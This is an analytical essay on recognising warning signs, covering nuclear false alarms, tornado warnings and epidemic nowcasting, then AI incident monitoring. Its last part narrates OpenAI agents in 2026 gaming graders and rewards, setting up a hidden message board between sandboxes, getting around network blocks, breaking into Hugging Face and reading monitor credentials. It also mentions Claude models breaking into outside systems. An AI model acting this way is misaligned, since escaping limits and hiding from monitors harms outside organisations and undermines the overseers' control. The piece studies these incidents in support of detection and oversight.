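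Checking an alarm can be worthwhile even when a mistaken response would do little harm. Until June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. Both appeared on the same boards, so the comparison took very little time. It would have shown that both June alarms and the 1979 alarm were false, because those faults were in NORAD's computers, not the sensors. It would not have helped Petrov, whose false alarm began in the sensor.

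A precaution can also be more dangerous than it looks to the people who take it. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign. But when journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert, raise their own and set off a chain reaction, one Pentagon official would not rule it out.

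Opinions differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June incidents had brought the United States close to nuclear war, because they said people had corrected the machines' errors at every step. Staff of GAO, the US Congress's audit office, told a committee in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, that the same alarms could have gone worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Brown counted 50 to 60 such tests a year. If the sensors had detected a real launch during a false alarm, it would have weakened the check that exposed these alarms as false.

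### Whether false alarms wear out trust

After the June 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". The May 1973 alert may have had this "cry wolf" effect on Israel's leaders, but a single case cannot show how common the effect is. Tornado warnings in the United States provide far more data. The National Weather Service issues thousands a year, and for about three-quarters of them, no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires.

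Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes did more harm where this share, the false-alarm ratio, was higher. In their regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004, an increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries, other things being equal. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

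This is strong evidence of a link, but it is indirect because the regression covers deaths and injuries, not whether anyone ignored a warning. Deaths are also concentrated in a few storms. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010) describes a data set for the same years with almost 21,000 tornadoes, of which only 347 killed anyone. Injuries are more widely spread, with 1,988 tornadoes causing at least one, so the similar 2009 result for injuries strengthens the evidence.

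For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. They urged caution about the result, and only 11% of the households in the sample responded.

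Most people interviewed in the study thought false alarms were rare in their area, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. The actual share of warnings that were false predicted whether people acted, but how common they believed false alarms to be did not. If false alarms reduce trust, people may be reacting to experience without keeping count. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that the study did not measure.

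Trainor and colleagues list many earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not make people less willing to respond. A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), later drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. It found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings the county had received predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

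These studies make a cry-wolf effect plausible but do not establish how large it is. They also concern members of the public, who receive a few warnings a year and decide for themselves whether to respond. People who monitor AI systems for a living might see several false alarms a day, so the effect could be stronger for them. But an employer can require staff to respond and check that they do, which the Weather Service cannot do with the public.

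Forecasters can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they issue a warning, but they will then miss more tornadoes or warn of them later. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally, so the Weather Service could not save lives just by accepting shorter notice in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. By 2017 forecasters had nonetheless raised their threshold for warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons saw merit in the change.

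Better instruments can avoid this trade-off. The Weather Service installed Doppler radars, which show the winds inside a storm, between 1992 and 1997. According to Sutter and Simmons, the radars raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35% to 60% and the average notice from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes. The share of false warnings also fell, from 79% to 76%, and expected deaths fell by 45%.

Even if people keep trusting warnings, the time they lose to them adds up. Sutter and Simmons valued the hours that Americans spent under tornado warnings at about $3 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes in their estimate. That is probably too high, because it counts everyone in a warned county as if they had stopped what they were doing. But even a brief precaution can become expensive when a warning covers many people who are in no danger.

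The calculation should also include any loss of trust. In the AI example, pausing on all 106 alarms, 105 of them false, left a gain of $94 million. If each false alarm did more than about $900,000 of damage by making people slower to respond to later alarms, pausing every time would no longer be worth it. Nobody has measured that damage for the people who monitor AI systems.

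## Estimating an epidemic from late reports

During the missile alerts, officers had to decide whether an attack was happening. In an epidemic, people often learn fairly quickly that something is wrong, but not how large the outbreak is. Patients fall ill days before anyone counts them, so today's total describes the outbreak as it was some time ago. Nowcasting corrects for this delay. Health authorities used it in Germany in 2011, during a food poisoning outbreak that shows what the method needs to work.

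### The German outbreak of 2011

In May 2011, people in northern Germany began to fall ill with O104:H4, a rare strain of *E. coli*. Most had diarrhea, often bloody. Some developed hemolytic-uremic syndrome (HUS), in which a toxin from the bacteria destroys red blood cells and damages the kidneys. The source was contaminated sprouts. By late July the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, had received reports of 3,842 cases, including 855 of HUS, and 53 patients had died, according to *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks*. Germany had previously seen about 1,000 cases a year, mostly in children, whereas this outbreak mainly affected adults.

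The alarm came from a hospital in Hamburg, where three children with HUS arrived on the same day. This was a strong sign of an outbreak, because the city normally had only three or four cases a year. *Epidemiological and Ecological Characterization of the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Hamburg, Germany* (Tahden, Manitz et al., 2016) counted 21 there from 2005 to 2010. When the institute sent a team to investigate, at least 147 people in Hamburg already had symptoms, but the city's health departments had received reports of only nine.

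Much of this gap came from ordinary paperwork. A hospital reported a case to the local health department, which passed it to the state health department, which passed it to the Robert Koch Institute. *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection* (Altmann, Wadl and colleagues, 2011) found that reports moved faster than the law required, but half of the HUS reports still took more than five or six days from the patient's admission to hospital, and 12% took longer than 15 days.

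### How the estimate works

Höhle and an der Heiden (2014), in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, set out to estimate how many HUS patients hospitals had really admitted each day. They chose the admission date because it was more reliable than the date of first symptoms. The method starts from a table that has a row for each day on which cases occurred and a column for each length of delay. With invented numbers, it might look like this on a Friday evening:

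| Day admitted | Reported the same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 4 | 4 | not yet | 12 |
| Thursday | 4 | 5 | not yet | not yet | 9 |
| Friday | 5 | not yet | not yet | not yet | 5 |

Statisticians call this a reporting triangle because the known numbers form a triangle. Reports about the later days have had less time to arrive, so the fall from 12 to 5 in the last column may not mean that the outbreak is fading.

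To correct for this, analysts need the delay distribution *F*, where *F*(*d*) is the share of reports that arrive within *d* days. If 40% usually arrive within three days, the 12 cases reported for Tuesday suggest a true number of about 12 / 0.40 = 30. In general,

estimated cases = cases reported so far / *F*(days elapsed).

If 30% of reports arrive within two days, 20% within one day and 10% on the same day, the estimates for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday are 40, 45 and 50, so the outbreak is growing even though the reported counts are falling.

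Analysts first have to estimate *F*. Simply counting the delays among reports that have already arrived would overstate the share of short delays, because a patient admitted yesterday can appear in the data only if the report took a day or less. In 1994, the statistician Jerald Lawless published a solution that works backward from the longest delay. Suppose that no report takes more than two days. Among patients admitted at least two days ago, analysts find that 20% of reports took the full two days, so 80% arrive within one day. They then look at patients admitted at least one day ago, counting only reports that arrived within one day. If half of these took exactly one day, the share that arrives on the same day is half of 80%, or 40%. Each step uses only admissions old enough for reports with the relevant delay to have arrived.

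The result is still uncertain. If each case has a 40% chance of appearing in the data within three days, 12 reports are compatible with about 19 to 47 cases at the usual 95% level. Friday's estimate of 50 is based on five reports and has a range of about 18 to 110. Both ranges assume that analysts know *F* exactly, which they never do. Höhle and an der Heiden considered estimates for the latest three days too dominated by chance to communicate.

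Estimates for several days also give a growth rate. If the number of cases rises from *N*₁ to *N*₂ in *k* days, the daily growth rate is *r* = ln(*N*₂/*N*₁)/*k*, and the doubling time is ln 2/*r*. A rise from 30 on Tuesday to 50 on Friday gives

*r* = ln(50/30)/3 ≈ 0.17, and a doubling time of 0.69/0.17 ≈ 4 days.

In practice, analysts fit a curve through many days, because two are too few to estimate a growth rate. The outbreak would be shrinking if Friday's true number were 18 and doubling every 1.6 days if it were 110. But a growth rate is less sensitive than a total to some errors. If *F* is too high by the same factor at every delay, all the estimates are too low by that factor and the growth rate does not change.

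### How well it worked

The Robert Koch Institute produced its first nowcast on June 2, when the outbreak was already well known. The outbreak was recognized without nowcasting, because a hospital had three sick children and a health department understood how unusual that was. The nowcasts later helped the institute judge each day whether the outbreak was still going on and whether control measures were working.

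After the outbreak, when the true numbers were available, Höhle and an der Heiden compared several methods on 330 nowcasts, ten for each day from June 2 to July 4. Lawless's formula typically missed by 2.5 admissions, and the truth fell outside its 95% range 16% of the time instead of 5%. When no reports have arrived for a day, the formula estimates zero admissions with no uncertainty, since zero divided by anything is zero. Höhle and an der Heiden's most elaborate method typically missed by 1.9 admissions. It worked very well once the outbreak had passed its peak, but early on, when an accurate estimate would have been most useful, it had too little data to do better than simpler methods.

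A change in the delays caused much of the difficulty. On May 23, officials asked health departments to pass on suspected HUS cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and reports began to arrive faster. This helped the response, but it made estimates based on the old *F* too high. If the share of reports that arrive within three days rises from 40% to 60%, 12 reports in that time mean 20 cases, but an analyst who has not noticed the change will estimate 30. For the most recent days, a method that ignored the bias toward short delays did better than one that corrected for it, because the bias happened to match the faster reporting. When Höhle and an der Heiden simulated an outbreak with constant delays, the corrected method did better.

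Other parts of the reporting chain did not speed up. In Hamburg, the median time from first symptoms to a report at the health department rose from four days in late May to seven in late June, though by then the city had only about 11 cases a week.

Later methods allow for such changes. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) lets the delays vary over time and by day of the week. Sudden changes remain difficult, and *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) proposes a new method partly because an established one could not follow them.

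### Missing reports and misleading substitutes

Nowcasting estimates how many cases people will eventually report, so it misses cases that no one ever reports. In early 2020, US guidelines largely limited COVID-19 testing to people who had recently been to China or had been in contact with a known case. This left out anyone who had caught the virus from a stranger in Seattle, so *F* was close to zero for those infections.

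The Seattle Flu Study was already collecting nasal swabs from local people with respiratory symptoms. In late February its researchers, led by Helen Chu, tested some of the swabs for the new virus without waiting for regulators' approval, and found it in a teenager who had not traveled recently. In *Cryptic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State*, Bedford and colleagues (2020) later used virus genomes to trace most of the state's early infections to a single introduction in late January or early February, so the virus had been spreading for weeks when Chu's team found it. The team found it because they already had samples and tested them without requiring a reason to suspect each patient.

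Google Flu Trends tried to avoid slow reports by estimating flu-like illness from Google searches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point the system predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as official figures showed.

"The Parable of Google Flu" gives two main reasons for the errors of Google Flu Trends. The developers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched just 1,152 data points, so some terms matched only because they were also popular in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, which changed what people searched for. A simple projection from two-week-old official reports did better than Google Flu Trends, and combining the two did better still. A fast substitute can therefore be useful if somebody keeps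 checking it against the slower reports.

### Nowcasts of AI incidents

Nobody appears to have published a nowcast of loss-of-control events. The closest work, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), corrects for reporting delays in incidents involving deepfakes and self-driving cars. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news reports. The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, but the fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average.

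California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which allows a rare test of the database against official reports. Abraham and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two. The monthly numbers had a correlation of 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay never raised it above 0.20. When they sorted the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to nearly zero, while heavy press coverage pushed the database's numbers up.

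The comparison is slightly unfair, because the database also includes some incidents outside California and some with driver-assistance systems. Still, it suggests that late reporting was not the main problem. The database mostly reflected which incidents became news, and a better estimate of *F* cannot correct for that. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who heads the organization behind the database, concluded that nowcasting AI incidents is possible but "super hard".

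### What would count as a case

Epidemiologists agree on a case definition before they count cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose doing the same for AI with a standard question: how many events of a given kind occur in a given period among a group exposed to a given risk? Naming the exposed group matters because raw counts mix how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. If AI companies run twice as many tests this year, they may have twice as many incidents even if their systems are no more dangerous.

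For loss of control, the question might be how many test runs each month end with an AI agent inside a system it has no permission to enter, counting only runs in which the agent could reach the internet. This includes break-ins that did no damage. Wei and Heim's work on incident reporting similarly includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

An estimate can change enormously depending on what is counted as a case. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, cite these figures from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An analyst could record the attack as one case or as 700.

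Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching database entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries covered many conversations, and they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 instances. For recognition, counting whole events makes the most sense, because responders who discover one of 700 cooperating agents are close to discovering the rest.

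### When incidents began and when they became public

Calculating a delay requires two dates, and public databases often give only one. The AI Incident Database's page *Claude* dates one break-in by Anthropic's model Claude to July 30, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. A monitor run by the OECD lists *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) under September 1, although the events took place between April and July. The totals also keep changing, and according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, even the numbers for past years are not final.

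Company statements and press reports give better dates for some cases.

| Case | Began | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests do not run on contractors' traffic | May 2025 | April 2026 or later | At least 11 months |
| A Claude model breaks into an outside system during a test | January 2026 | September 2026 | About 8 months |
| An internal agent at Meta posts advice without permission | March 2026 | March 2026 | About a week |
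| Claude models break into three organizations during tests | April 2026 (earliest case) | July 30, 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents start sending each other messages | May 2026 | Early August 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 10 days |
| A Claude model takes unauthorized actions online in a UK government test | July 2026 | August 4, 2026 | Less than 5 weeks |
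| A Meta model breaks into another company during a test | Not public | Early August 2026 | Unknown |

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in safeguards, not a loss of control. The table includes the case as an example of a problem that began in 2025 and took a long time to come out. The two OpenAI rows could count as parts of one event.

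The reporting delay seems to depend mostly on whether anyone noticed at the time. Staff at Meta acted on the agent's unauthorized advice, and for nearly two hours employees could see data they had no permission to see. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* covered it the following week. But Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching old records. It made contact with two of the affected organizations, and neither had detected anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The January case took even longer because that search missed a batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

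### Whether the method carries over

Höhle and an der Heiden estimated their delays from 658 cases, while the table above has only seven with a known start. Five of the seven became public within four months, which would put *F* at about 71%. But with so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 29% and 96%, so there could have been 10 to 34 events four months ago for every ten reported. Even that range is too optimistic, because it treats the seven as a random sample. The table cannot include cases that are still secret, which have the longest delays.

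Reporting delays also change over time. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, found three cases by the next day and published them on July 30, urging other laboratories to do similar reviews. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported its case on August 4. Within about two days, Meta had also confirmed a case, the latest in a string of similar admissions, according to Fortune (2026).

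These six cases began over a period of months, but the number of people looking for them suddenly increased, and the number disclosed rose from one to six in about 16 days. Counting the cases by date of disclosure would have made them appear to double roughly every six days, like an epidemic.

The German order of May 23 also changed the reporting delays abruptly, and Höhle and an der Heiden could include it in their model because they knew its date and whom it covered. An analyst could treat July 21, 2026 the same way, but with less success, because the German order went to all health departments at once, whereas each AI company decides for itself whether to search, how far back to go and what to publish.

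Reports can also arrive in bunches because of publishing schedules. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models. The publication dates of those 21 depend on when Anthropic releases a model, not on when the incidents happened.

The 2026 cases are not independent. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments built by the same outside company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That company, Irregular, also ran the test in which Meta's model hacked another company, after mistakenly giving the model internet access, as The News reported. The five cases are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread problem than five unrelated ones would be. But investigators can use a shared source to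 find more cases, as they did with the sprouts in Germany.

Some cases may stay hidden, which is a harder problem. Unlike the bacteria that cause HUS, an AI system might delete its logs or mislead its operators, as the coding assistant did in 2025. Doctors in Germany had a legal duty to report HUS, but companies have mixed incentives to report AI accidents. McGregor points out that they need accident records to improve their products, although the same records raise questions of legal liability. Public attention can inflate the number of reports, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, says underreporting is probably by far the larger effect.

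A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no loss-of-control event is under way. Suppose that 5% of these events become public within a month. Even if 58 began this month, there would be a 5% chance that none had become public by the end of it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 100. That is probably the right course for now for the number of loss-of-control events under way.

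### Searching instead of waiting

The Seattle approach applies to AI better than the German one. AI companies store transcripts of what their models do, much as the flu researchers had stored swabs, and can search them without waiting for a victim to complain. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, about 1 in 23,500, had led to break-ins.

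Monitoring needs base rates like this one. However, it covers only one company's security tests, and four of the six runs attacked the same organization. It also leaves out the batch of transcripts that the search missed. But the rate does not depend on what journalists found interesting, and other companies could calculate the same figure for their own tests.

Regular searches would also shorten the recognition lag. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. A company that searched every transcript nightly might have found in a day cases that took Anthropic up to four months to find. It would also know when each case began, and over time those dates could provide the delay distribution now missing.

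Companies can estimate how many cases a search has missed. Suppose two teams search the same transcripts separately. The first finds 20 cases and the second finds 15, with five cases on both lists. The second team therefore found a quarter of the first team's cases. If it also found a quarter of all the cases, there are about 60 in total, and the two teams together have found only 30. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adapts it to gaps in the logs of AI agents, but tests it only on synthetic data.

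The calculation assumes that a case found by one team is no more likely than any other case to be found by the second team. If both teams find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. If an AI system hid its actions well enough that neither team could find them, those actions would not affect the estimate.

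## Inside OpenAI, May to July 2026: ten weeks of signs

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they spent about two months doing things they were not supposed to do. They tried to fool the programs that graded their work, but OpenAI later found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. Employees saw some of this activity in late May, late June and early July. Each time, the tests continued or soon resumed. OpenAI says it did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

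The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026, which includes a chronology timed to the minute. The Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company about the break-in earlier that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, so OpenAI had reason to word the report carefully. The report also rarely explains why staff decided as they did, so the reasons for several decisions have to be inferred. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture".

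### The agents and their test

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. The agents still need to install software, so in the spring of 2026 OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. Agents in different sandboxes shared one set of login credentials for this server, so agents that were supposed to work separately could all read and write files there.

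The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a security flaw in software and write a program that exploits it. OpenAI turns off some safeguards for this test to measure the most a model could do. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few OpenAI employees used. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

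The cybersecurity test setting made the signs harder to interpret. An agent probing a network would be alarming in most workplaces, but probing for weaknesses is part of such a test.

### May: notes on a file server

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files it could only get from the internet. It tried to get online by attacking Artifactory. The attack failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and writing their own.

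OpenAI does not report that any employee saw the May 12 note at the time. It would have been easy to overlook, because the agent had used credentials OpenAI gave it and exploited no flaw, a small text file on a file server looks harmless, and the request was mild. The note mattered because an agent had found a way to reach others outside its own sandbox.

By May 26, agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say how the team classified what it saw. The forbidden access could easily have looked like a mistake in someone's settings, because some research work was allowed to use the internet through a controlled service and the rules differed between projects.

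Only one team at OpenAI knew about the message board in late May, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company "knew" then. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of it in early July, so either nobody had told them about the observation or its meaning had not been clear to them.

### June 27: a correct explanation and no action

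On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries connections on many computers to see which respond.

The responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

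OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the nature of the test suggests one. Security staff who receive an alert usually want to know whether an intruder has got in, and they can normally close the case once they trace the activity to one of their own company's tests. In this case the test itself was the problem, so tracing the activity to it should have made them more concerned.

For the responders, the message board connecting agents that should be separate was much stronger evidence of an escape than the port sweep, because sweeps are common in cybersecurity tests and such boards are not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 test in 1,000 turns into an escape, and that a sweep occurs in every escape and in half of all ordinary tests. Seeing a sweep then raises the probability of an escape only from 0.1% to 0.2%. If agents set up a message board in every escape but in only 1% of ordinary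 tests, seeing the board as well raises the probability to about 17%, assuming the two signs are independent. In the earlier example, pausing a run was worthwhile when the probability of an escape was above 0.5%, so the sweep alone would not have justified a pause, but the board would have.

It is hard to say how poor the decision was without knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff handled that month. If cybersecurity tests set off several a week and all the others were harmless, dismissing one more out of habit was understandable.

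### July 4 to 8: repairing the server

The run continued for another week. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4, and on July 5 OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert. Responders found an unauthorized account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on July 6 they brought up a rebuilt server without the shared credentials and with the known weak points blocked. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

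This was a quick and competent response to a hacked server. The innocent explanation this time was that another company's software had a flaw, but fixing it did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the unauthorized route to the internet. Agents began trying to reach outside websites through the rebuilt server when it was less than 12 hours old. Three early attempts failed. Another succeeded just after midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 8, about a day after the tests had resumed. That afternoon the agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server by a different method.

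The leaders of incident response did not know at this point that a message board existed, or why communication between agents mattered. Yet the on-call responders had identified the board eight days before the repair, and another team had seen it a month before that. At Pearl Harbor, too, different offices had held different pieces of the evidence. Grabo meant her single chronology for this situation. Three entries, for late May, June 27 and July 5, would have shown agents repeatedly going beyond their limits with growing success.

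OpenAI later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". It came to see the cause as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer does not want. People who think they are dealing with a security fault ask how the attacker got in and whether that route is closed. If they think the model is misaligned, they also ask what it will try next, and they have less reason to restart it once the server works.

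### July 8 to 20: the break-in and its discovery

OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between July 8 and July 18, although there were signs. On July 9, network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet, but the agent found a way around them. Agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. On July 10, they found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shared them on the message board.

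The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's own systems at 4:38 a.m. UTC on July 11. By July 13 they had run commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

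The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 p.m. on July 19 and was about a different problem, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The cybersecurity monitoring tool had detected unusual activity involving accounts and permissions, which staff again traced to ExploitGym. This time they stopped the test, but they didn't begin shutting it down until 5:37 p.m., about five and a half hours after the alert.

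In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool. Still, a slow response can give an AI system time to disable the alarm.

OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day.

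The agents' actions at Hugging Face do not appear to have set off any alarm at OpenAI. The company found out because agents later attacked OpenAI too, in activity that was not part of the break-in. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face's investigators recognized the server's address.

Some press accounts give a different date for when OpenAI recognized the event. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (IANS Research, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting, based on sources, that OpenAI determined on July 16 that its agent was responsible but did not contact Hugging Face until July 20. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. If July 16 is correct, OpenAI recognized the event four days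 sooner than it says, but let the tests run for three more days and did not tell Hugging Face for four. OpenAI's version is more detailed, and its inquiry as a worried customer on July 17 makes more sense if it did not yet know. However, the evidence for that inquiry also comes from OpenAI.

### How long recognition took

The lag depends on which sign counts as the start. The table gives the time from each sign to the July 19 alert. It took another day to understand that the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

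| Sign | Date | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed | Days to July 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | May 12 | No one | 68 |
| Message board and forbidden internet access | About May 26 | An internal team | About 54 |
| Port sweep | June 27 | On-call responders | 22 |
| Unauthorized administrator account on the server | July 5 | Incident responders | 14 |
| Internet access after the repair | July 8 | No one | 11 |
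| First confidential data from Hugging Face | July 11 | No one | 8 |

The event could reasonably be said to start at several of these points. The note of May 12 was outside the agents' limits, but operators could have ended that training run at any time, so it was not yet a loss of control in the full sense. By late June the situation was closer to one, because the agents had administrator rights on a shared server. The repair of July 5 and 6 could also count as the end of one event, with another beginning on July 8. According to a summary of METR's investigation, OpenAI dated the incident July 7 to 13. The METR team, which included a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research, went back to June 26. Both periods leave out the signs from May.

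Of the 68 days starting May 12, about 54 came after at least one team had seen the message board. Better detection could have saved at most the first two weeks. After that, OpenAI needed people to pass on what they had seen and someone to combine their reports.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's headline goes further and says they could have prevented the breach. The events of early July give reason to doubt that. OpenAI interrupted the agents on July 5, when it took the server away, but they were back on the internet within three days. Stopping the run on June 27 might have delayed them about as long if staff had then closed one route and restarted. Pausing an AI agent, like disconnecting Knight Capital's router, works even if nobody understands the fault, but only until someone restarts the agent.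 Deciding whether to restart it requires understanding what went wrong.

### Signs that OpenAI found only afterward

After the incident, OpenAI used AI to review millions of records of past training and testing, including the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The reviews showed that the behavior had been growing for some time.

In one training run that contributed to the research model, the agents probed their computing environment beyond the permitted limits more and more often. Training had rewarded some of this. OpenAI trains agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did to get them. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social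 media post a particular time stamp, which the site's interface did not allow. It discovered that its browser had unrestricted rights over the computer and used them to change the time.

The reviews also covered unauthorized communication between agents. Its overall rate stayed roughly constant during the training run, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, became sharply more frequent. An indicator based on severity would have shown this change, which the total number of incidents hid, provided that the monitor could distinguish a stray note from an exchange of answers.

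A further sign was in the test itself. The creators of ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. A comparison of the two groups shows how strong the association was:

(93% / 22%) / (7% / 78%) ≈ 47.

Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as tasks that at least one model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and some had far higher reasoning limits than any customer gets.

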